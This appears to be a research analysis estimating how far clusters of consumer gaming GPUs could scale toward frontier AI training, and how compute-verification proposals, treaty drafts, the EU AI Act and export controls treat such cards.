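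The closest match to Puro-2B is a run that further pretrained Qwen3-1.7B, whose design Puro-2B nearly copies, on Turkish legal text. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% utilization for this run on up to 400 H100s and, at its fastest, 7.35 million tokens per second, or about 18,400 per H100. Each RTX 5090 processed about 20,300 tokens per second in Puro-2B's first phase and 16,200 in its second, roughly matching an H100 with about a fifth of its peak BF16 throughput. FP8 is part of the reason why the RTX 5090s kept up. The H100 run also spread a very small model over hundreds of fast chips, which makes it hard to keep them busy. The comparison is evidence that gaming cards suit small models, but it is weak evidence of how they would compare with H100s on a large one.

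Gaming clusters often have higher utilization than data-centre runs. But the data-centre runs were mostly larger, with faster chips that are harder to keep supplied with data. In the one direct comparison, on the same model and batch, the gaming cards did not have higher utilization than the A100s.

### Best results and typical results

Nearly all the gaming-card figures are the best their developers could obtain. Schultheis and Alistarh chose the fastest combination of batch size, recomputation and offloading for every model. Sun and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each schedule. Luo and colleagues compared every candidate way of dividing Puro-2B. Such tuning is a sensible way to test software, but the results poorly predict what another group would get on its first attempt.

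Lambda's tests on data-centre accelerators indicate how much tuning matters. With the default settings of TorchTitan, a widely used training program, Llama 3.1 70B ran at 24% utilization on B200s. Lambda's engineers raised this to 50%, mainly by recomputing less and turning off tensor parallelism. The defaults dated from the A100, which has less memory. Lambda sells computing services, so it has an interest in showing a large improvement, but tests on gaming cards show a similar gap. On four RTX 4090s, the general-purpose program LLaMA-Factory trained a 14-billion-parameter model in BF16 at half LLMQ's speed, or about 34% utilization instead of 67%.

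Short tests, such as those of MEPipe and RoundPipe, also leave out the time that long runs lose to interruptions. Beam's utilization fell from 21% to 18% once its developers included restarts. Apertus's developers estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is nearly 9 million chip-hours instead of 6 million, which would lower average utilization from 32% to 21%. No published utilization figure for a run on a local gaming cluster includes interruptions.

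Failed attempts are also missing, since a group whose gaming cluster kept crashing or ran at 15% would have little reason to write a paper about it. But the published rates may also understate what is possible. Nvidia's licence gives operators of large gaming clusters a reason to keep successful runs quiet, and a well-funded team could spend longer on tuning than a university laboratory can. The published rates show what skilled developers achieved on small clusters under good conditions, and are neither an average for all gaming clusters nor a proven upper limit.

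## Extrapolating to frontier-scale training

Puro-2B's training, the largest completed pretraining run on gaming cards, took 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Pluralis-8B took somewhat more, but professional cards did most of the computation. The strongest models released in 2026 probably took between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6,000 to 18,000 times as much as Puro-2B.

That range is uncertain because AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates these totals from public information. The first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and it projected from past growth that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models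 released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. These totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

Since McCandlish said "most", the largest Claude models may still have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who replied to backslashN, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

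### A best-case projection

In the second phase of Puro-2B's training, each RTX 5090 performed 192 TFLOP/s. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, one card at that speed performs

192 × 10¹² × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.66 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 6,000 cards. At 575 watts each, the cards alone would draw 3.5 megawatts.

| Training run (FLOP) | Multiple of Puro-2B | RTX 5090s for 100 days | Power for the cards (MW) |
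|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 600 | 6,000 | 3.5 |
| 10²⁶ (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 6,000 | 60,000 | 35 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ (Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0) | 18,000 | 181,000 | 104 |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ (Nesov's guess for the next model) | 89,000 | 904,000 | 520 |

For comparison, about 2,900 H100s running at 40% of their BF16 peak would complete the smallest of these runs in the same time, drawing about 2 megawatts.

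The projection is a best case. It assumes that a card works as fast in a cluster of thousands as in one of 96, that it never stops, and that a model hundreds of times larger than Puro-2B trains just as efficiently. It also assumes FP8 arithmetic. Luo and colleagues estimate that Puro-2B would have needed 34% more card time to reach the same quality in BF16. A larger model could do more of its arithmetic in FP8, because the output layer, which runs in BF16, would be a smaller part of the work. If FP8's share rose from 72% to the 91% in LLMQ's test, the card's combined peak would rise by 17%. Most other differences between a small cluster and a large one would reduce the speed.

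### Memory

Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes up 16 TB, which fills the memory of 500 RTX 5090s, leaving no room for activations.

Frontier models may be larger still. Many are mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer and send each token to only a few of them. Such a model needs arithmetic only for the parameters each token uses, but memory for all of them. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token, one-eighth of the total. The total would then be 3.6 trillion, and the training state would fill 1,800 cards.

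Together, the 60,000 cards in the 10²⁶ projection would have 1,920 TB of memory, 120 times the training state of the trillion-parameter model. Communication would be the difficulty, because each copy of the model has to be spread over hundreds of cards that must constantly exchange data.

If the model has 120 layers of equal size, each has 8.3 billion parameters. Splitting the master weights and optimizer state across the whole cluster leaves very little of them on each card, but one layer's BF16 weights and gradients still take up 33 GB, slightly too much for a 32 GB card. This model would therefore need tensor parallelism or offloading. Puro-2B's developers could leave out tensor parallelism because their layers were small.

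With four cards per layer, a copy of the model would occupy 480 cards, and 60,000 cards would hold 125 copies. The model would fit in the cards' memory. Each card would hold about 8 GB of weights and gradients. With recomputation, the first stage would also have to store the inputs for about 120 sequences at a time, adding 6.5 GB per card if its four cards divide them.

Tensor parallelism is less of a problem here than in a small model, because arithmetic grows faster than traffic as layers get wider, and each layer would represent a token as about 26,000 numbers. At the 16.3 GB per second that Luo and colleagues measured among four cards with standard software, the exchanges would take about 30% as long as the arithmetic. In the 1-billion-parameter example at the start, the exchanges took three times as long as the arithmetic, even at the full speed of the link.

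These figures come from a calculation. The largest published test on several servers, MEPipe's training of a model with 34 billion parameters, is far smaller. Offloading across thousands of servers would leave each with plenty of main memory, unlike SlideDP's workstation, but the speed of offloading at that scale is unknown.

### Communication

The 125 copies also have to sum their gradients before each update. In this example, the eight cards in a server would together hold 33 GB of gradients, and the server would have to send about twice that, or 66 GB. At the rates that Luo and colleagues measured across three servers, the exchange would take 7.4 seconds with standard software or 3.3 seconds with modified software.

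The amount each server sends hardly changes as copies are added, since the factor 2(*n* − 1)/*n* is already close to two. But the arithmetic for each update is divided among more cards and finishes sooner, so the exchange takes up a growing share of each update's time. The calculation also assumes that 7,500 servers can communicate as fast as three. Nobody has published a measurement of that for gaming cards, and a single congested link can delay every server in a network of this size.

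Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data begins to limit data-centre training runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that communication delays make runs above 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impractical unless batches become much larger. The lower limit is about 70 times Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0. A cluster of gaming cards would reach its limits at a smaller scale because its links are slower, but no comparable estimate exists.

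Mixture-of-experts models put much more strain on the links. If a layer's experts are on different cards, every token has to travel to its experts and back in the forward pass, and its gradients have to make the same trip in the backward pass. Suppose a model has 60 layers, represents a token as 7,000 numbers, sends it to eight experts in each layer and uses 37 billion parameters for it. In 16-bit numbers, one token then generates

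60 × 4 × 8 × 7,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 27 MB

of traffic. An RTX 5090 at Puro-2B's speed would do the token's arithmetic in 1.2 milliseconds. If the experts were in different servers, a card's share of a 400-gigabit-per-second connection would need 4.3 milliseconds to send the data, even with the network running at its full rated speed.

Keeping all the experts for a layer in one server would avoid most of the network traffic. At the rate that Luo and colleagues measured for an all-reduce among eight cards with standard software, the transfers would still take about 1.6 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic. Sending the numbers in 8 bits would halve the transfer time, and the cards could do some of the arithmetic during the transfers. A mixture-of-experts model might therefore run at a reasonable speed, but no one has published a pretraining test of a large one on gaming cards. The nearest measurement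 is RoundPipe's LoRA run with a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which eight cards were only 3.8 times as fast as one. RoundPipe moves the experts' weights to the cards instead of moving tokens to the experts, so its result is only weak evidence about how long moving tokens would take.

Pipeline traffic is the smallest of these problems, and it shrinks relative to computation as layers get wider. The literature review in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) suggests that, partly for this reason, training over slow connections may be further along than many researchers realise.

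Compression can reduce the traffic further. *Subspace Networks* (2025) tested the method of compressing activations that Pluralis later used in its public runs. Models with 8 layers (2 billion parameters) and 16 layers (3.5 billion) learned about as well as uncompressed versions, and the method also worked with 32 layers. Depth matters because if the compression lost information, errors would build up from layer to layer and make deeper models worse. The tests used A100s, although the method is intended for people with cheaper cards. A frontier model would have several times as many layers and hundreds of times as many parameters.

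### Batch size

Adding copies of a model speeds up training only if each batch has enough text to keep them all busy. Each update uses the average gradient over the batch to estimate the best direction in which to change the weights. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but past a certain size the improvement is too small to matter. Doubling the batch then doubles the arithmetic for each update without reducing the number of updates needed.

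The largest useful batch size for a trillion-parameter model is uncertain. Puro-2B used 6.3 million tokens per update. Epoch AI assumes that the best batch size grows with the amount of training text raised to the power 0.3, so going from Puro-2B's 1.4 trillion training tokens to 20 trillion would raise it only to about 14 million tokens. But Epoch AI also gives a batch of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The table shows what each batch size would mean for the 60,000 cards, with 4,096 tokens per sequence. The idle shares come from the formula used for MEPipe, with 120 pipeline stages.

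| Tokens per update | Arithmetic time (s) | Gradient exchange (s) | Idle share, whole sequences | Idle share, four slices per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 3.3 | 3.3–7.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 14 million | 7.3 | 3.3–7.4 | 81% | 52% |
| 63 million | 33 | 3.3–7.4 | 49% | 19% |

The cluster would be nearly useless with Puro-2B's batch size, but it could work reasonably well with DeepSeek-V3's if it also cut the sequences into slices, as MEPipe does. Doubling the number of cards at that point would not double the speed. With whole sequences, 120,000 cards would train only about 1.3 times as fast as 60,000, even ignoring the gradient exchange.

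The 6,000-card run is much easier. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model of about 290 billion parameters. If the model had 80 layers, each layer would fit on one card, and the cluster would hold 75 copies of the model. With 63 million tokens per update, the cards would be idle 28% of the time if they processed whole sequences, and exchanging gradients would add 6% to 14% to the arithmetic time. This is broadly in line with MEPipe's imitation of 2,048 cards, which lost about a quarter of the speed per card. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP looks plausible on paper, although the cluster would have more than 60 times as many cards as any published one.

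Some methods avoid the limit by letting the copies differ for a while. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each copy makes many updates on its own before all the copies combine their changes. The researchers found only a small loss of quality with as many as 500 updates between exchanges, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. INTELLECT-1 used this method with 100 updates between exchanges, and Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as an ordinary one trained with a similar amount of compute.

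Training becomes less efficient as the number of model copies grows. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, so matching the single-copy result would take 1.5 times as much compute. If every further eightfold increase in copies multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as centralized training.

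By that rule, the 125 copies in the example would need 2.6 times as much compute. If the operators added cards instead of training longer, they would also be adding copies, which would raise the requirement again. The calculation settles at about 400 copies and 193,000 cards, more than three times the original number. Epoch AI calls its extrapolation naive, and extending a result from eight copies to hundreds could make the estimate too high or too low.

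Measurements with larger numbers of separate model copies are scarce. The tests in *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) went from 12 to 96 GPUs. Accuracy fell by between 2% and 23.4% when each GPU exchanged data only with its neighbours in a ring, and by between 1.4% and 5% when each exchanged data with all the others. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists its model sizes, number of workers and simulated bandwidth differences among its limitations.

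Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, because there are many ways of reducing traffic that developers have not yet combined, though it warns that not all of them will work. But methods such as DiLoCo need a whole copy of the model at each location, so each location in the trillion-parameter example would need a cluster of 480 gaming cards with fast connections between them.

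### Failures

Reliability is the least known of these factors, because no one has published a failure rate for even a small gaming cluster. The only available figures are for data-centre accelerators.

Meta's Llama 3 405B run averaged one interruption per 49,000 card-hours. MEPipe uses an older rate from OPT-175B that is four times as high. The table applies both rates to the projected clusters, with an assumed ten minutes for each recovery.

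| Cluster | Time between failures | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 cards | 2–8 hours | 2–8% |
| 60,000 cards | 12–49 minutes | 17–45% |

These losses exclude work done since the last checkpoint, which the cluster has to repeat after a failure. Gaming cards may also fail more often than accelerators. If they failed at three times the higher rate, a cluster of 60,000 cards would have a failure every four minutes and spend most of its time recovering.

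But a cluster can keep training through some failures. In Pluralis-8B, when a node left, other copies of the same stage took over its work. A local cluster could do the same, but it would need spare cards and would have to let the copies differ slightly. Nobody has published a test of this approach on thousands of gaming cards.

### Falling compute requirements

The projection treats the compute behind today's frontier models as fixed, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms rather than larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models since 2023. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without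 any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

Nesov estimates that methods that became available during 2026 make training about three times as efficient. A model as capable as Fable 5.0 would then take 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶, which would reduce the best-case projection from 181,000 cards to 60,000. If developers made a similar gain every year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP and 6,000 cards a little over two years later. On a much smaller scale, Puro-2B's shorter run roughly matched Qwen2-1.5B with a sixth of the arithmetic.

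However, only developers who know the methods can make these savings. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, IT之家 reports, so even other leading companies may need more compute for the same result. Finding the methods also takes a lot of compute. Kaplan adds that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still require enormous amounts of it. The total for a single training run includes this compute only if it was used in that run.

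Falling prices are weaker evidence. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. But this is the price of using a model. It does not measure how much compute training takes, because it also depends on chips, competition and the efficiency of the software that runs the model.

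### Distillation

A developer can also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. The larger model's answers are more useful training data than ordinary web text, so the smaller model needs less training to reach a given level. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Claude Opus 4.8 partly this way, by training an existing model further with the help of a larger one.

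Distillation reduces the compute needed to train the second model, but somebody must first pretrain the larger one, and the developer needs access to its weights or its answers. Generating the training text also takes compute, about two operations per parameter in use for each token. A trillion tokens from the 37-billion-parameter example above would therefore take 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than four times the total for Puro-2B. A smaller set of carefully chosen examples would take much less. Unlike pretraining, generating text needs no exchange of gradients, so separate groups of cards can each produce a share of it.

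### Reinforcement learning on loosely connected cards

The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning contributes a lot to recent models, but Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet according to 机器之心 they scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than either but scored 137, lower than o1.

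Generating attempts at problems works well over slow connections, because each machine works by itself and sends back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, while the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model are 64 GB. The machine also has to download the model's weights, which are as large as the gradients and take 43 minutes at 200 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, it can keep working with its old copy during the download. According to Epoch AI, these copies are often two to five updates out of date.

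The American company Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized run of its kind when Epoch AI surveyed the field in December 2025. The run further trained QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained to reason. More than 800 nodes generated several attempts at each problem, and the software discarded any group of attempts that were all equally good, because the model could learn nothing from them. Each update therefore required more attempts, which increased the share of the work done by the loosely connected machines that generated them. These machines used four times as much compute as the nodes that updated the weights.

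Gaming cards are relatively good at generating tokens. To produce one token, a card reads all of the weights in use from memory but does very little arithmetic with each, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. An RTX 5090 has 21% of an H100's BF16 speed but 53% of its memory bandwidth. It can also hold a 32-billion-parameter model if each weight is stored in 4 bits, for a total of 16 GB. INTELLECT-2 confirms that the method works over the internet, but Epoch AI does not break down the run's nodes by type of card, so the run does not measure how well gaming cards perform.

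Larger models reduce the advantage. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 16 RTX 5090s to hold its weights, even at 4 bits each. Those cards would have to be close together, because every token passes through all of them before the model can begin the next. If each transfer between cards took 50 milliseconds over the internet, a single attempt of 10,000 tokens would take more than two hours. The cards could work on many attempts at once, but the training nodes would then receive results from a model many updates old.

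Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2 began with one that Alibaba had pretrained, and the nodes that updated it still had to exchange data quickly. For its successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect moved the whole run to a central cluster. Loosely connected cards could do much of the work of improving a good pretrained model, but they would not replace the pretraining.

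### A moving frontier

More efficient methods also help the leading companies, whose amount of hardware is growing rapidly. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that, more recently, the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year.

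Comparing only the size of single runs may understate this advantage. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the training speed of a frontier data centre at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Matching that at Puro-2B's speed per card would take 1.6 million RTX 5090s. Such a data centre could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days, while the 60,000 cards in the projection would need 100 days. A company can therefore repeat a failed run, compare several versions and spend most of its compute on experiments. The operators of the gaming cluster could make only one attempt about every three months, so they would have far fewer trials to get the model's design right.

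Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about five-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but does not expect them to. It uses Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that once reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, as a guide to how much hardware volunteers might supply. That equals about 12,700 RTX 5090s at Puro-2B's speed, enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

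The moving frontier matters only to a developer trying to match the best models, who would have to keep up with both better methods and more hardware. A developer trying to reach a fixed level of capability would need fewer cards each year as methods improved. Replying to backslashN, who regards Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, Nesov similarly says that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. In the best case, 10²⁵ FLOP would require 6,000 cards and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require 181,000.

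## How verification proposals treat gaming cards

Whether an AI agreement would cover a large cluster of gaming cards depends on which hardware its inspectors track. Most detailed verification proposals cover data-centre accelerators and either exclude gaming cards or leave their status open.

### Shavit's case for leaving them out

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check each other's large training runs. Software built into each tracked chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The chip's owner would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to compare the fingerprints with the records. Governments would also keep a register of who owns each chip, starting at the factory.

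The register would cover accelerators such as the A100 and H100. Shavit distinguishes these from "consumer-oriented GPUs with lower interconnect bandwidth", such as the RTX 4090. The main technical reason for the distinction is that accelerators have faster links, which Shavit considers crucial for dividing a model among many chips. Shavit adds that accelerators use less energy and that licence terms often keep gaming cards out of data centres. The ethical reason is that enforcing rules on small-scale training would mean policing what people do on their own computers, which Shavit regards as unacceptable.

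The published runs weaken the technical argument, at least for small and medium-sized models. Shavit expected large-scale training on consumer chips to be substantially slower and more expensive. In the MEPipe test, however, 64 RTX 4090s matched 32 A100s, whose servers cost much more. The argument may still hold for frontier models, whose layers are too large for one card.

It might seem that millions of extra cards would overwhelm the inspectors, but Shavit's formula implies otherwise. For a 90% chance of catching a run, the number of chips to inspect each month is roughly

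2.4 × (FLOP that all the chips could perform in a month) ÷ (FLOP of the run)

Shavit applies the full formula to a future stock of ten million accelerators, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. Ten million RTX 5090s would need only about 16,000 inspections a year, because the run would occupy a much larger share of the slower cards and a random sample would find one of those used sooner. The harder problems would be giving the cards new firmware to keep the log, registering millions of owners, and getting inspectors into private homes.

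Shavit accepts that the system can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size because some chips are untracked. In case bad actors become able to train at large scale on consumer chips, Shavit suggests looking for the data centres themselves, regulating the fast switches that connect many servers, or attaching a monitored processor to each card. The published runs give some support to regulating switches, because the Puro-2B and MEPipe clusters both used InfiniBand, a type of network that households don't need.

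### Chip type or computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) defines AI chips as "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases", which leaves out gaming cards. It also recommends excluding small-scale AI computing from governance, partly to protect privacy. Both the definition and the recommendation would exclude a gaming PC. They conflict for a warehouse with thousands of gaming cards, because the chips are exempt but the computing is not small-scale.

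The evidence supports an exemption for small-scale computing much more strongly than an exemption for a type of chip. Four RTX 4090s would need about six years to pretrain a 32-billion-parameter model, and gaming cards did only about a tenth of the work for Pluralis-8B. No published result suggests that individual owners could train anything close to a frontier model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a cluster as large-scale if one entity controls it and it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, even if it is spread over many locations. By peak BF16 speed, 1,000 H100s equal about 4,700 RTX 5090s. Puro-2B's 96 cards equal 20 H100s, far below that threshold. The best-case projection for 10²⁶ FLOP uses 60,000 cards, which equal about 12,700 H100s and are well above it.

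Baker and colleagues set their threshold for monitoring clusters so high partly because of gaming cards. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so to police clusters of only tens of accelerators, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. The calculation uses INT8, a format for whole numbers, in which an RTX 4090 runs at a third of an H100's speed. In BF16 training it runs at a sixth, so 100 cards would equal about 17 H100s. Baker and colleagues leave open which chips to monitor, and they list the RTX 5090 as a possible edge case, along with older accelerators such as the A100.

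Another group of proposals would build the controls into the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss accelerators that work at full speed only with an approved set of other chips. They assume that frontier training requires high-bandwidth links, though they warn that better methods for decentralized training could change this. A limit built into accelerators would not restrict gaming cards, so it would need a separate rule on total computing power.

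O'Gara and colleagues mention gaming cards as a commercial problem. Customers have bought large numbers of them and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms, so chipmakers may have their own reasons to want monitoring. These purchases also make it more likely that unpublished clusters exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight earlier proposals by the problem each solves. Their own analysis covers only accelerators. They state that "consumer GPUs and CPUs are out of scope" and leave to further research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. They do expect any given limit to become harder to maintain as training moves to consumer cards and distributed hardware. The published runs partly answer whether gaming cards could be used for a violation, because that depends mostly on how low the agreement sets its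 limits.

### A limit of 16 H100s

The lowest limits are in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of 16 H100s to that of a well-funded university laboratory. It says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware and that the limits are meant to exempt most household use.

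Gaming cards would count towards the limit only if the agreement defined them as AI chips, and its technical body could revise that definition. The drafters evidently considered chips other than accelerators, since Koopmanschap and Barten found export controls on non-AI chips in only this one of the eight proposals.

If the cards did count, the result would depend on the measure. Scher and colleagues express 16 H100s as 15,824 TFLOP/s, as 1,280 GB of memory, or as a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184. TPP, a measure from American export rules, is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, using whichever format gives the highest result. An RTX 5090 reaches 419 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic if it also accumulates in 16 bits, so its TPP is 419 × 16, or about 6,700. The table converts three published clusters into H100s by each measure.

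| | By BF16 speed | By TPP | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, phase 1 (24 RTX 5090s) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| MEPipe (64 RTX 4090s) | 11 | 21 | 19 |
| Puro-2B, phase 2 (96 RTX 5090s) | 20 | 41 | 38 |
| RTX 5090s needed to reach 16 H100s | 76 | 38 | 40 |

The larger Puro-2B cluster exceeds the limit by every measure, and the MEPipe cluster exceeds it by two of the three. BF16 speed is the most relevant measure for training, but it does not include the advantage the RTX 5090 gains from FP8. TPP overstates how fast gaming cards can train, because it is based on a speed they reach only at a precision too low for normal training.

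The hardware limit works as its drafters intend. At the speed of Puro-2B's second phase, 76 RTX 5090s would need 2.2 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount above which the draft prohibits training. A household with one or two gaming PCs is far below the hardware limit. However, an animation studio or internet café with 80 RTX 5090s in one building could exceed it without training a model, so a rule that counts gaming cards would need a way to quickly confirm that such owners aren't training models.

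### Limits on the size of a training run

Laws and draft agreements also limit the total number of operations in a training run. These limits apply to any hardware, including gaming cards. The table lists the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and its last column divides each limit by the 1.7 × 10²² FLOP used to train Puro-2B.

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it applies | Multiple of Puro-2B |
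|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 0.6 |
| 10²³ | Ban on post-training, Scher and colleagues | 6 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on any training, Scher and colleagues | 60 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act; licensing in two other drafts; ban in a third | 600 |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting under a US order, since revoked | 6,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in the two drafts with licensing | 60,000 |

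The EU's limit is the only one in the table that is law today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The model's developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU relies on developers to report their own training compute and has no independent technical way to check their figures. This matters more for gaming cards than for rented accelerators, for which a cloud provider at least has billing records.

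The American order, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, also required operators to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed in BF16 would take about 477,000 RTX 5090s. Two of the draft agreements would require a licence at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 480 and 4,800 cards. The definitions of a regulated cluster thus range from 76 RTX 5090s to nearly half a million.

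No model known to have been trained mainly on gaming cards comes near the EU's limit. Puro-2B exceeds the lowest limit in the table, so under the draft by Scher and colleagues, its developers would have needed approval for the run and a monitored facility for its second phase. Pluralis-8B, at about 3 × 10²² FLOP, would also have needed approval. Published fine-tuning runs are far too small for any of these rules to apply. The LoRA example with Llama 2 70B took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the limit for post-training. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuned models can do serious harm and thinks other laws should address this.

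Scher and colleagues justify the low limits by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also point out that some strong models were trained with only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

How much gaming cards matter depends on the compute threshold an agreement sets. An agreement that bans only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP can probably ignore them, since a violation would take about 600,000 RTX 5090s running for 100 days even in the best case. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take about 600 cards, only six times as many as in the largest published cluster. Published runs are close enough to that scale to be useful evidence, and an exemption for all gaming cards would be hard to defend.

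### How export rules classify the cards

American export controls show that a government can classify gaming cards by performance. Ansari describes the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, which use performance thresholds to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The 2023 rules set the main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. They exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only below that limit.

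| Card | TPP | Status under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | about 2,300 | Exempt |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | Restricted |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Restricted |

Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card for the Chinese market. The US government has changed its chip rules several times since 2023, so each card's status may have changed.

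The rule combined an exemption for ordinary consumer products with a limit that applied to everything, which is a workable model for an agreement. But it judged each chip separately, so any number of RTX 3090s passed, although enough of them together could outperform a restricted accelerator. Whether a card was exempt also depended on the choice of measure. By BF16 training speed alone, the RTX 4090 would have scored about 2,600 and the RTX 5090 about 3,400, and both would have been exempt.

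### Finding large concentrations

Counting gaming cards by their combined power is useful only if inspectors can find the clusters. For accelerators, Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that an agreement could track new chips, because production passes through very few companies. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The RTX 4090 and 5090 use ordinary graphics memory and don't need this packaging, so monitoring at those two points would miss them. But a single company designs their chips and TSMC manufactures them, so an agreement could count new cards at the factory. Tracking the cards after that is much harder, because shops sell them one at a time to the public.

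In their analysis, existing chips are the weakest point of any agreement, even without gaming cards. They judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, but that detection is much less certain for smaller or deliberately concealed sites. The inefficiency of gaming cards helps inspectors, because matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 47,000 RTX 5090s in nearly 6,000 servers, and the cards alone would draw 27 megawatts.

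Many safeguards work on any kind of chip. Ansari rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as ready for use now, while on-chip meters still need years of research. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A cluster of thousands of gaming cards needs more servers, and probably more maintenance, than an equally fast cluster of accelerators, so more people may know about it.

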